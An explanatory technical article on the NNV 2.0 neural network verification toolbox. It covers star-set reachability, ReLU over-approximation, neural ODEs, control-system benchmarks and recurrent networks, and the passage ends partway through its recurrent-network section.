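# NNV 2.0: the neural network verification tool from Vanderbilt's VeriVITAL lab

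## How NNV works and what version 2.0 added

NNV, short for Neural Network Verification, is an open-source MATLAB toolbox for proving properties of neural networks. Given a network and a set of possible inputs, NNV computes the reachable set, which is every output the network can produce from those inputs, or a somewhat larger set that contains it. It then checks whether any of the computed set falls in a region the user has marked as unsafe. The VeriVITAL research group at Vanderbilt University develops the tool. Hoang-Dung Tran began the work at Vanderbilt and, after moving to the University of Nebraska, contributed much of the method with his own group there. Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023) presented the second version in *NNV 2.0*, a paper at the Computer Aided Verification (CAV) conference.

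Testing cannot settle questions of this kind, because the input set is usually infinite. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first produced a 2 GB table of manoeuvres and then compressed it into 45 small neural networks that take up 3 MB. Bak, Tran and colleagues point out in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) that the compression is not exact, so someone has to check that the networks still behave correctly, for instance that they advise a turn whenever two aircraft approach head-on. Formally, for a network F, an input set I and an unsafe set U, the task is to show that F(I) and U have no point in common. Robustness of an image classifier can be stated the same way, where I holds all slightly altered copies of an image and U holds all outputs in which some wrong label scores at least as high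 as the right one.

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) described the first version in *NNV*. It handled feedforward networks, in which data passes straight through a series of layers, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. It also handled neural network control systems, feedback loops in which a network steers a physical system called the plant. Users could represent sets in several ways. Polyhedra gave exact results but were so slow that most ACAS Xu runs timed out. Zonotopes, a simpler kind of set explained below, were very fast but gave much looser results. Star sets did best overall, and the second version builds mainly on them.

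Version 2.0 added support for neural ordinary differential equations, recurrent networks and semantic segmentation networks. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and their co-authors had already developed the methods in separate papers between 2021 and 2023, so version 2.0 mostly combines them in one tool.

### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁, …, αₘ that multiply the basis vectors. In the notation that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, use for the tool's latest version, the set is

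Θ = { x : x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q }

The matrix P and the vector q list the constraints, one per row. The interval [−1, 1], for example, is a star with centre 0, a single basis vector 1, and the two constraints α ≤ 1 and −α ≤ 1. Any bounded convex polyhedron {x : Ax ≤ b} is also a star, with the origin as centre, the unit vectors as basis, and A and b as P and q.

A zonotope uses the same formula, but its only constraint is that each weight lies between −1 and 1. Zonotopes are therefore symmetric about their centre, so a zonotope cannot be a triangle.

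The reason for writing sets this way is that most of the arithmetic in a network is affine: a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Substituting a point of the star gives

W(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + αₘ(Wvₘ)

The right-hand side is again a star, with centre Wc + b and basis vectors Wv₁, …, Wvₘ. The weights are the same as before, so the constraints Pα ≤ q do not change. The step takes one matrix multiplication per basis vector plus one for the centre, and it introduces no error. There is no known efficient way to do this in high dimensions with a polyhedron in half-space form.

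Intersecting a star with a half-space takes just as little computation. If V is the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors, the condition Hx ≤ g becomes (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, which adds one row to P and q.

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, extended the idea to images. In an ImageStar, the centre and the basis vectors are themselves images. For example, a 4 × 4 grey image in which one pixel may vary by up to 2 in either direction needs a single basis image, with a 1 at that pixel and zeros everywhere else, and the constraint −2 ≤ α ≤ 2 on its coefficient α. Convolution is affine, so NNV applies the filter and bias to the centre image but only the filter to each basis image. Average pooling and batch normalisation work in much the same way. ImageStars made it possible to analyse VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more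 than 100 million parameters, although only for small input sets derived from known adversarial attacks.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of the image, is not affine. Suppose the patch around the disturbed pixel holds the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0. The maximum is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1. NNV can split the ImageStar at α = −1 and continue with two exact pieces, or it can use a single piece that encloses both. For the single piece, it introduces a new variable β for the maximum, with the constraints β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6, where 6 is the highest value any pixel in the patch can reach. The same choice between splitting and enclosing arises far more often at the activation functions.

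### Passing a star through a ReLU

The usual activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. NNV processes the neurons of a layer one at a time, finding the range [l, u] that each neuron's input x can take over the star. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and NNV sets that neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. Neurons with l < 0 < u are harder to handle because the ReLU's graph has a kink at zero.

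With exact-star, NNV cuts the star in two at x = 0. It leaves the part with x ≥ 0 unchanged and sets the neuron's entry to zero in the part with x < 0. Each of these stars may split again at the next neuron. The union of the final stars is exactly the reachable set.

In the worst case, a network with N neurons produces 2^N stars, but the number is lower in practice. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, reports a test on a 300-neuron ACAS Xu network in which the reachable set consisted of 421 stars. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* lists some ways to keep the number manageable: discarding branches whose constraints contradict each other, spreading the rest over several processor cores, and dividing the input set into smaller pieces so that fewer neurons cross zero. None of these removes the exponential worst case, and exact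 verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Exact analysis can also identify every input that causes a violation, whereas random sampling can often find one quickly but cannot delimit them all. Every output star keeps the weights α of the input star, so intersecting it with the unsafe region gives constraints on α. Applying those constraints to the input star's centre and basis vectors gives exactly the inputs that cause the violation. In the test just mentioned, 60 of the 421 stars reached the unsafe region, and NNV computed the complete set of unsafe inputs from them in about a second.

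With approx-star, NNV never splits. It gives the neuron's output a new variable y and encloses the kinked graph in a triangle:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The two lower edges follow the two straight pieces of the ReLU, and the upper edge joins (l, 0) to (u, u). For a single neuron considered alone, this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Each crossing neuron adds one variable and three constraints, so the description of the set grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of doubling at each. Zonotope methods must use a parallelogram because they cannot represent a triangle. DeepPoly, a rival method from ETH Zurich, uses a triangle but keeps only one of the two lower constraints.

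A small network shows how the methods differ. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let one neuron compute a = ReLU(x) and another b = ReLU(−x), and let the output be a + b. The output equals |x|, so its true range is [0, 1].

Tracking each neuron with a separate interval puts a and b each in [0, 1], so the output is in [0, 2]. The upper bound is too high because a and b depend on the same x and cannot both be 1, and the intervals do not record that dependence.

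With approx-star, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The triangle for a gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the triangle for b, whose input is −x, gives b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives a + b ≤ 1. The lower constraints give a + b ≥ 0, so approx-star finds the true range, [0, 1]. Its set still contains points that cannot occur. At x = 0, the constraints allow a = b = ½, which gives an output of 1, but the network's actual output is 0.

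Exact-star splits the set at x = 0 into two stars. One has x ≥ 0, a = x and b = 0, and the other has x ≤ 0, a = 0 and b = −x. Neuron b needs no further split, because −x does not change sign within either star. Each star covers one arm of the graph of |x|, and neither contains an impossible point.

The impossible point does no harm if we only need the range of a + b, but it can do harm one layer later. Suppose the network then computes a − ReLU(a − b), which equals the smaller of a and b. In reality, one of the two is always zero, so this output is always zero. But approx-star allows a = b = ½, so the output can be as large as ½. It can also fall to −½, because approx-star uses another triangle for the new ReLU. Small excesses like this accumulate over many layers, which is the main weakness of all over-approximate methods.

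### Saving linear programs

Both star methods need the ranges [l, u], and computing them takes most of the time. For a zonotope, the range of a coordinate is the centre's entry plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the corresponding entries in the basis vectors. For a star, the weights obey arbitrary linear constraints, so finding the largest or smallest value of a coordinate means solving a linear program (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. One LP is quick, but an image network needs a great many. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues estimate that a layer of 224 × 224 pixels with 32 channels would take about 10 hours at a hundredth of a second per LP.

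Zonotope pre-filtering lets NNV skip unnecessary LPs. NNV attaches to each star a zonotope that contains it and checks the zonotope's bounds first. Suppose these are 0.2 and 3 for some neuron. The star lies inside the zonotope, so its own range cannot reach zero either, and NNV passes the neuron through without solving any LPs. If the bounds are −0.1 and 3, the star's range might include zero, so NNV solves the LPs. The true minimum may turn out to be 0.05, in which case the neuron needs no triangle. The filter does not reduce precision. Version 1.0 already had a cruder form, which estimated the ranges from the separate bounds on each weight.

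Relax-star can skip more LPs, but it gives up precision. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for networks that label every pixel of an image, where too many LPs remain even after filtering. The user chooses what share of the remaining LPs to skip, from 0 to 100%. For neurons whose LPs are skipped, NNV builds the triangle from the estimated bounds.

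The result stays sound because wider bounds produce a larger triangle that contains the smaller one. If the true range is [−1, 1] but the estimate is [−2, 2], the top edge at x = 0 rises from ½ to 1, and the triangle's area grows from ½ to 2.

Relax-star uses one of four rules to choose which neurons still get an LP. The random rule chooses them at random, the area rule favours those with the largest estimated triangles, the range rule favours those with the widest estimated ranges, and the bound rule uses the size of the estimated bounds. At 0% relaxation, relax-star is the same as approx-star. In general, the relaxed set contains the approx-star set, which contains the exact set (*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026).

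How many LPs a user can skip without losing results depends on the network. In the ablation study of *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), on a benchmark of protein graphs, skipping half the LPs halved the running time and verified as many cases as approx-star for input perturbations up to 0.01. On ACAS Xu, however, NNV could not settle any property when it skipped all the LPs. There seems to be no way to predict how many a given network needs, so in practice users have to find the setting by trial.

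### What the verdicts mean

Once NNV has the output stars, it intersects each with the unsafe region and solves one more LP per star to check whether the intersection is empty. If every intersection is empty, the property is verified. This holds for exact-star, approx-star and relax-star because all three are sound, meaning that the sets they compute contain every possible output.

If an intersection is not empty, the verdict depends on the method. With exact-star, every point in the set is a real output, so the property is violated. With an over-approximate method, the overlap may consist entirely of outputs the network cannot produce, like the output 1 at x = 0 above, so the verdict is "unknown". In the extended example, when NNV checks whether a − ReLU(a − b) stays below 0.4, approx-star returns "unknown" and exact-star returns "verified".

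Exact-star is therefore complete, meaning it settles every question if it finishes. But Bak and colleagues note that even on small networks, tools that are complete in theory can run for days without a result. Completeness also requires activation functions made of straight pieces. For smooth ones such as the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, NNV offers only over-approximation.

NNV can sometimes resolve an "unknown" result by running the network on random inputs from the input set. An unsafe output proves that the property is violated. In version 1.0, this search ran after an inconclusive analysis. In *Verification Methods*, VeriVITAL now recommends sampling first and computing reachable sets only if no counterexample turns up. NNV also follows this order in the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP. If sampling finds nothing and the analysis is inconclusive, the user can try a more precise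 method or a smaller input set.

The 2020 tool paper by Tran and colleagues uses the labels SAT and UNSAT inconsistently. They define SAT as safe in the text, but in the results table they count the networks they proved safe as UNSAT. The current documentation uses UNSAT for safe throughout.

### The other changes in 2.0

Much of the remaining work made the tool easier to use. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced version 1.0's separate classes for feedforward and convolutional networks with a single class that also covers the three new kinds. NNV can now load networks directly from ONNX, a common format for exchanging models between deep learning programs. Previously, it needed a separate conversion tool and supported only feedforward networks from ONNX. It can also load properties written in VNNLIB, the verification community's format for specifying input sets and unsafe regions. In principle,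 a benchmark written for another verifier can therefore run in NNV without conversion, provided that NNV supports the network's layers.

Users can also choose the LP solver. The default is linprog, from MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox, with the free solver GLPK as a fallback. NNV also works with any solver that the optimisation package YALMIP supports.

Version 2.0 added the leaky ReLU activation function, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. It also supports satlin and satlins, which clip their input to [0, 1] and [−1, 1] respectively, though satlin already appears in the feature table of the 2020 paper. All three functions consist of straight pieces, so NNV can split or enclose them much as it does the ReLU. Version 2.0 also added new layer types, mainly to support segmentation networks, which shrink an image and then enlarge it again. Max-unpooling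 puts pooled values back at the positions they came from, transposed convolution enlarges an image with learned filters, and dilated convolution spreads a filter's weights apart so that it covers a wider area.

NNV relies on a good deal of third-party code. It uses the MPT toolbox for operations on polyhedra, MatConvNet for some convolution and pooling operations, and HyST to translate descriptions of plants. NNV is free, but it runs on MATLAB, which is commercial, and the installation instructions in VeriVITAL's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* also require nine MATLAB add-on toolboxes. The group provides ready-made copies that run online for people without a licence.

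The most important program NNV borrows is CORA, a reachability analyser for systems that change continuously over time. NNV can compute the image of a star set under an affine map exactly, but the solution of a nonlinear differential equation is not an affine function of its starting point. NNV therefore uses CORA to enclose the possible trajectories in zonotopes. As a result, a proof about a nonlinear plant depends as much on CORA's code being correct as on NNV's.

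## Neural ODEs and control systems: from a fixed-point model to adaptive cruise control

An ordinary network transforms its input in a fixed number of steps, one per layer. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, changes its state continuously instead. A network g gives the rate of change of the state z:

ż = g(z),  z(0) = z₀

A numerical solver starts from the input z₀ and computes the state at some final time. That state is the output. The idea dates from 2018 and attracted interest because these models use memory efficiently and can learn from irregularly sampled data.

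Neural ODEs have two main uses. In an image classifier, a neural ODE can replace a stack of similar layers. Training then fixes the final time, usually at 1, and only the final state matters. A neural ODE can also model a physical system, in which case z is the system's state and the user chooses how far ahead to look. The states along the way then matter too, since a car at a safe distance after five seconds may have been too close after three.

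Most practical models mix neural ODEs with ordinary layers. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) defines a general neural ODE, or GNODE, as any sequence of neural ODEs and ordinary layers with at least one neural ODE. This includes augmented neural ODEs, which add extra dimensions to the state. A one-dimensional neural ODE cannot send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, because the two trajectories would have to cross, and solutions of ż = g(z) never cross. With a second dimension, the trajectories can go around each other.

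Earlier verification methods handled only pure neural ODEs and gave only statistical guarantees. The 2022 method was the first deterministic one for GNODEs. It began as an extension of NNV and became part of the main tool in version 2.0.

### Computing the reachable set

NNV analyzes a GNODE layer by layer, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input. For ordinary layers, it uses the star methods described above. For a neural ODE, the method depends on whether g contains activation functions.

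If g contains no nonlinear activations, its weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix A, and the equation becomes ż = Az + c. At any fixed time t, the solution is e^(At)z₀ plus a term that does not depend on z₀. This is an affine function of z₀, so NNV can map a star through it exactly. For example, suppose ż = −z and the starting points fill [1, 2], which is a star with centre 1.5 and basis vector 0.5. After one unit of time, every point has been multiplied by about 0.368, so the new centre is 0.552 and the new basis vector is 0.184.

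With tanh or sigmoid functions in g, the solution is no longer affine. A simpler nonlinear equation, ż = −z², illustrates this. In one unit of time it takes 1 to 0.5, 2 to 0.667, and the midpoint 1.5 to 0.6, whereas an affine map would take the midpoint to 0.583. In several dimensions, this nonlinearity gives the set curved sides, which no star has. NNV therefore uses CORA here, as it does for other nonlinear plants, with either zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the weights, so they can follow a curved shape more closely. CORA can run either kind with settings that the user fixes or that it adapts during the computation, giving four methods.

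NNV also has to convert sets between layers. Every zonotope is already a star, so it can enter a ReLU layer unchanged. To convert a star with general constraints to a zonotope, NNV has to enclose it in one, which may be larger than the star.

The analysis is sound because, if the set entering a layer contains every possible input to that layer, the set leaving it contains every possible output. It is incomplete because CORA's enclosures, like those of approx-star, may be too loose to show whether a property holds.

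The same algorithm covers a control loop whose plant is a neural ODE. The controller reads the plant's state, then holds its command constant for one control period while the plant moves, before reading the state again. Writing out the periods in order gives an alternating sequence of controller layers and neural ODEs, which is a GNODE. A five-second run with a control period of 0.1 seconds contains 50 copies of the controller and 50 of the neural ODE. Any excess in the plant's computed set goes back into the controller at the next period, so over-approximation can build up much faster than in a single pass through a network.

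### The cost of nonlinear dimensions

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the four CORA methods on a model of a damped oscillator, with a limit of two hours per run. The zonotope method with fixed settings took 34 seconds with a two-dimensional state, 146 seconds with three dimensions and 441 seconds with four. The other three methods took up to 70 minutes on the two smaller models, and all of them timed out on the largest. The adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets, but the differences were visible only in enlarged plots. The group therefore used fixed-setting zonotopes for all its later nonlinear experiments.

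Linear neural ODEs scale much better. The same paper includes classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that use linear neural ODEs. NNV analysed all the convolutional versions, in which the neural ODE's state has 676, 1,690 or 2,704 dimensions. The largest took between 4 and 29 minutes per image, depending on the perturbation.

Running times for nonlinear neural ODEs are also hard to predict. In a test on random GNODEs with two nonlinear neural ODEs each, the second-largest model took 168 seconds for the smallest input set and 1,226 seconds for the largest. The largest model, whose neural ODEs had the same number of dimensions, took at most 244 seconds.

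### Flow*, GoTube and JuliaReach

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also ran three other reachability tools on pure neural ODEs. Flow* and JuliaReach are deterministic, like NNV. GoTube uses sampling, and its sets contain the true reachable set only with a stated probability. The table gives computing times in seconds for the longest run on each model and, for the two spirals, the widest input set.

| Model | Time horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNV |
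|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | timed out | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 2 s | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

Flow* was the fastest on the linear model but timed out on every nonlinear one. NNV and JuliaReach took similar times on the spirals. On the cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, JuliaReach was more than 20 times as fast as NNV. NNV was almost four times as fast as JuliaReach on the ten-second attractor run, according to the authors' own figures, although they call JuliaReach the fastest tool across the board. JuliaReach computed smaller sets than NNV on everything except the linear spiral, and GoTube's sets were usually the largest.

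These figures are a rough guide, since the authors say they were not experts in every tool and tried only three to five parameter settings per benchmark. The comparison also stops at ten seconds, so it hardly tests GoTube's main strength, which is long time horizons. Still, the results give little reason to choose NNV over JuliaReach for nonlinear neural ODEs on their own. NNV's advantage is that it can also handle the ordinary layers around them, including convolutional ones, whereas the other three tools could not analyse GNODEs in general.

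Manzanas Lopez and colleagues rely on this comparison in the NNV 2.0 paper and do not repeat it. They also mention, but did not run, GAINS, a newer verifier that represents the ODE solver's possible trajectories as a graph and propagates bounds through it.

### The demonstrations in version 2.0

For version 2.0, the group repeated three of the 2022 examples. The first was the fixed-point attractor, a pure nonlinear neural ODE with a five-dimensional state. With each input allowed to vary by ±0.01, NNV computed the reachable set over ten seconds of model time in 3.01 seconds. The same task took 7.5 seconds in 2022, but on an older computer. The example had no safety property to check, so it demonstrates only speed.

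The second example used the small and medium convolutional MNIST classifiers. NNV proved that both were robust on all five test images when every pixel could vary by ±0.5. It took an average of 16.3 seconds per image for the small model and 119.9 seconds for the medium one.

The ±0.5 perturbation is small. The NNV 2.0 paper does not give the pixel scale, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2022) test the same models with the same value and state that their scale runs from 0 to 255. On that scale, ±0.5 is about 0.2% of the range. This is less than the step between adjacent grey levels, so the set contains no 8-bit image other than the original.

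The 2022 experiments are more informative because they used 50 images and larger perturbations. NNV proved the small model robust on 98% of images at ±0.5, 86% at ±2, and 78% when 80 pixels could each vary by ±25.5, a tenth of the range. It proved the medium model robust on every image in all three settings. The small model may still be robust on the images for which NNV found no proof.

### Adaptive cruise control

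The third example is adaptive cruise control, which the group has used as a benchmark since before version 2.0. A car follows another on a straight road and is meant to hold a set speed of 30 m/s without getting too close. The controller is a network with five ReLU layers of 20 neurons each and a linear output layer. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference between the two cars' speeds, and it outputs an acceleration command.

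In the original benchmark, the plant consists of ordinary equations of motion. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, write them out. For each car, with position x, speed v, actual acceleration a and commanded acceleration a_c, they are

ẋ = v,  v̇ = a,  ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²

The last equation makes the actual acceleration lag behind the command, and its final term represents air drag. At the start, the front car is at 90 to 110 m and travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The rear car is at 10 to 11 m and travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The front car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must satisfy

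x_front − x_rear ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_rear

The required distance grows with the rear car's speed. Since the condition is linear in the state, the unsafe region is a half-space, and it is easy to check whether a star set intersects it.

The initial gap is between 79 and 100 m, and the required distance is about 52 m. NNV computes the range of each quantity over the five seconds. The ranges never overlap, so NNV verifies the property. This comparison is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because both quantities depend on the rear car's speed.

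The scenario leaves a wide margin even if the rear car ignores the braking and holds 30.2 m/s. In the worst case, the front car would cover about 139 m in five seconds and the rear car 151 m, so a gap of 79 m would shrink to about 67 m, well above the required 52 m. The proof rules out a controller that accelerates enough to use up this margin from any starting state in the set, but it gives little evidence of how the controller behaves when the gap is already near the limit.

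Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept this controller in 2022 and tried it with three plants: the original equations and two neural ODEs trained on simulation data. The neural ODEs learn only how the accelerations respond to commands, while position and speed follow from the usual equations. NNV verified all three systems, but the computing times differed by a factor of more than 1,000:

- 0.86 seconds with the linear neural ODE
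- 14.9 seconds with the original equations
- 998.7 seconds with the nonlinear neural ODE

The paper does not explain the spread, but most of it probably comes from how NNV treats each plant. The linear model needs only matrix operations on stars. The original equations need CORA, but their only nonlinear terms are the two for air drag. CORA replaces nonlinear dynamics with a simpler approximation over each short time step and adds a bound on the error. For a v² term, that bound is easy to compute. The nonlinear neural ODE passes the output of ten tanh neurons through four more, so CORA has to bound the error of nested tanh functions at every step.

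The original equations also gave the smallest reachable set, and the linear neural ODE gave the largest. So when the plant's equations are known, replacing them with a learned model helps verification only if speed matters more than precision. A neural ODE is useful when only measurements of the plant exist. In that case, a linear one that fits the data well enough takes far less computation to verify. Each proof also applies only to its own plant model. The 2022 paper gives no bound on how far the learned dynamics can differ from the original ones, so a proof for a neural ODE does not carry over to the car it models.

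The NNV 2.0 demonstration uses the nonlinear neural ODE, the slowest of the three, and again verifies the property. The paper gives no running time for this demonstration.

### Tests on other control loops

An early outside test showed how error builds up over repeated control steps. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, trained networks of different sizes to steer a point through a simple two-dimensional maze while staying inside a safe rectangle. They ran NNV for 50 steps on each network, and it finished within seconds every time. It proved safety even for the largest controller, which had two layers of 1,024 neurons, but failed on the controllers with two layers of 40 and two layers of 512 because the sets it computed extended past a corner of the safe rectangle. JuliaReach also failed on two controllers,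 those with layers of 512 and 1,024. Zhou and Tripakis cite the 2020 NNV paper but do not say which version they used.

Their own method proved that both of the controllers NNV could not settle were safe. It starts with a region that contains the initial states and lies inside the safe rectangle, and checks that a single step from anywhere in the region ends in the region. If so, the system can never leave it. Errors cannot build up because the method analyses only one step. The method took 0.7 seconds for the smaller controller and 3 seconds for the larger. However, someone has to propose a suitable region first, whereas NNV needs only the starting set.

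A broader test comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report the 2025 results for neural network controllers, with all tools running on the same server. The NNV developers help organise this category, and each team chooses the settings for its own tool. All the plants have explicit equations, so the results concern control loops, not neural ODEs.

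NNV settled 15 instances, verifying nine and finding six violated. Eight of these came from VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose plant moves in discrete steps under linear equations, which suits star sets well. The other benchmarks had 15 instances in total, of which NNV settled seven, JuliaReach 11 and CROWN-Reach 13. CORA, competing as a complete tool with its own network analysis, settled 12, plus one more for a reduced set of starting states. The instances on which NNV returned "unknown" included a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task that no tool solved in full.

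When NNV succeeded, it was usually slower than the other tools. The table shows times in seconds for five instances that all four tools verified. In TORA, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by rotating a weight.

| Instance | NNV | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 26.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Single pendulum | 99.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 25.0 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232.1 |
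| TORA, tanh controller | 63.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 405.3 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 |

A fifth tool, immrax, verified adaptive cruise control in 0.07 seconds, but it solved a different problem, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

Much of NNV's running time comes from dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, which reduces over-approximation but requires a separate analysis of each piece. For the pendulum, NNV used 1,400 pieces and JuliaReach used 12. For TORA with the tanh controller, NNV used 768, and JuliaReach did not need to divide the set.

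NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants, so the plant analysis alone is unlikely to explain why CORA does so much better. Looser bounds on the controller may be part of the reason. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compares several tools on tanh networks without a plant, using a new method based on quadratic constraints as the reference. Across 27 network configurations, approx-star's output ranges were 35.5% to 103.8% wider than the reference, while CORA's were 10.0% to 36.4% wider. In a control loop, that extra width enters the plant at every control period. Converting stars to zonotopes and back may add more width, whereas CORA can use polynomial zonotopes for both the controller and the plant.

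NNV did not take part in the 2026 competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists only CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, although its first three authors are from Vanderbilt. The benchmarks were the same as the year before, and JuliaReach was considerably faster on some of them. Its time on TORA with the ReLU controller fell from 232 to 66 seconds. Tumlin and colleagues still list neural ODEs and control systems among the features of NNV3, but their evaluation contains no new experiments on either.

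## Recurrent and segmentation networks: speaker recognition and labelled pixels

A neural ODE carries its state through continuous time. A recurrent network also carries a state, but updates it in steps, one for each item in a sequence such as a sound recording or a sensor log. This hidden state h is the network's memory. At step t, the network combines the previous hidden state with the current input xₜ:

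hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),  h₀ = 0

Further layers compute the output from hₜ. An early input can therefore affect every later output, so a verifier has to account for changes to the whole sequence.

The most direct way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it, writing out one copy per time step. This produces an ordinary feedforward network that existing tools can analyse. Unrolling introduces no error by itself, but the network gets deeper with every step. An exact method then has many more neurons at which it may have to split, and an over-approximate method adds some over-approximation error at each copy and passes it on to the next.

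An earlier tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the recurrent network and encodes it as one optimisation problem. This is exact, but the problem soon becomes too big to solve. RnnVerify, from *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks Using Invariant Inference* (2020), instead looks for bounds on the memory units that hold at every step, then analyses a feedforward network of the same size as the original, constrained by those bounds. That network's size doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, but the bounds may be too loose to determine whether the property holds.

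### Building each hidden state from the last

NNV uses a method that Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, developed for ReLU networks. It keeps a star set Hₜ for the hidden state and updates it at each step from the previous star and the set Xₜ of possible inputs:

Hₜ = ReLU((W Hₜ₋₁ + b) ⊕ U Xₜ)

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. To add two stars, NNV adds their centres, joins their lists of basis vectors and keeps both sets of constraints. This introduces no error, because the input at step t can vary independently of the earlier inputs.

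For example, take hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with every input in [1, 2]. After one step, the hidden state is a star with centre 1.5 and basis vector 0.5, whose weight α₁ lies in [−1, 1]. The second step halves the centre and basis vector to 0.75 and 0.25, then adds the new input with its own weight α₂. The new centre is 2.25, the basis vectors are 0.25 and 0.5, and the state lies between 1.5 and 3. Because α₁ still represents the first input, exact analysis can recover every pair of inputs that makes the output unsafe at step 2.

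The method avoids giving a solver the whole unrolled network at once, but the sets still grow with time. If all 40 entries of an input can vary, a 20-step sequence needs 800 weights before the ReLUs add any. With exact-star, a network with n hidden units and p outputs can produce up to 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps. Approx-star and relax-star produce only one star, but each crossing neuron adds a triangle to it at every step.

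### Where the speed-ups come from

The NNV 2.0 paper states that exact analysis is 10 times as fast as existing methods and that over-approximation is 100 to 5,000 times as fast. Both figures come from Tran and colleagues, but they are based on comparisons with different methods on different networks.

The factor of 10 comes from a comparison with RNSVerify on a small network with one recurrent layer, averaged over 25 inputs at 20 steps. Some of these inputs produced a single star and took about a hundredth of a second, while the slowest produced 4,181 stars and took 378 seconds.

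The other comparison, with RnnVerify, uses six speaker-recognition networks. Each has one or two recurrent layers, then five layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and chooses among 20 speakers. The name N4,2 means four memory units in the first recurrent layer and two in the second. The networks were trained on recorded speech, but the 25 test inputs are randomly generated vectors of 40 numbers, repeated unchanged at every step. An input is robust if the network still picks the same speaker at the last step when every number can vary by ±0.01. The table shows the number of inputs proved robust at 20 steps and the average time in seconds.

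| Network | RnnVerify | approx-star | relax-star, all LPs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2,0 | 25 (4.98 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| N2,2 | 25 (8.31 s) | 9 (91.68 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| N4,0 | 12 (150.75 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| N4,2 | 15 (14.07 s) | 18 (14.28 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| N4,4 | 8 (2.61 s) | 21 (509.02 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| N8,0 | 2 (14.37 s) | 17 (10.60 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

The largest speed-ups all come from N4,0 and N4,2. The highest in the paper's tables is 4,981 times, for N4,0 at 19 steps with every LP skipped. Approx-star was only about as fast as RnnVerify on N4,2 and N8,0 at 20 steps. On N4,4 it was almost 200 times slower, though it proved 21 inputs robust while RnnVerify proved 8. The "100 to 5,000 times" speed-up therefore applies to favourable cases, and a user should not expect it from a new network.

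RnnVerify's results are also in doubt. On the small network, it reported all 25 inputs robust at every length from 2 to 20 steps, but exact-star found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. RnnVerify still reported all 25 robust when Tran and colleagues raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1. Its apparent lead on N2,2 may therefore be an error.

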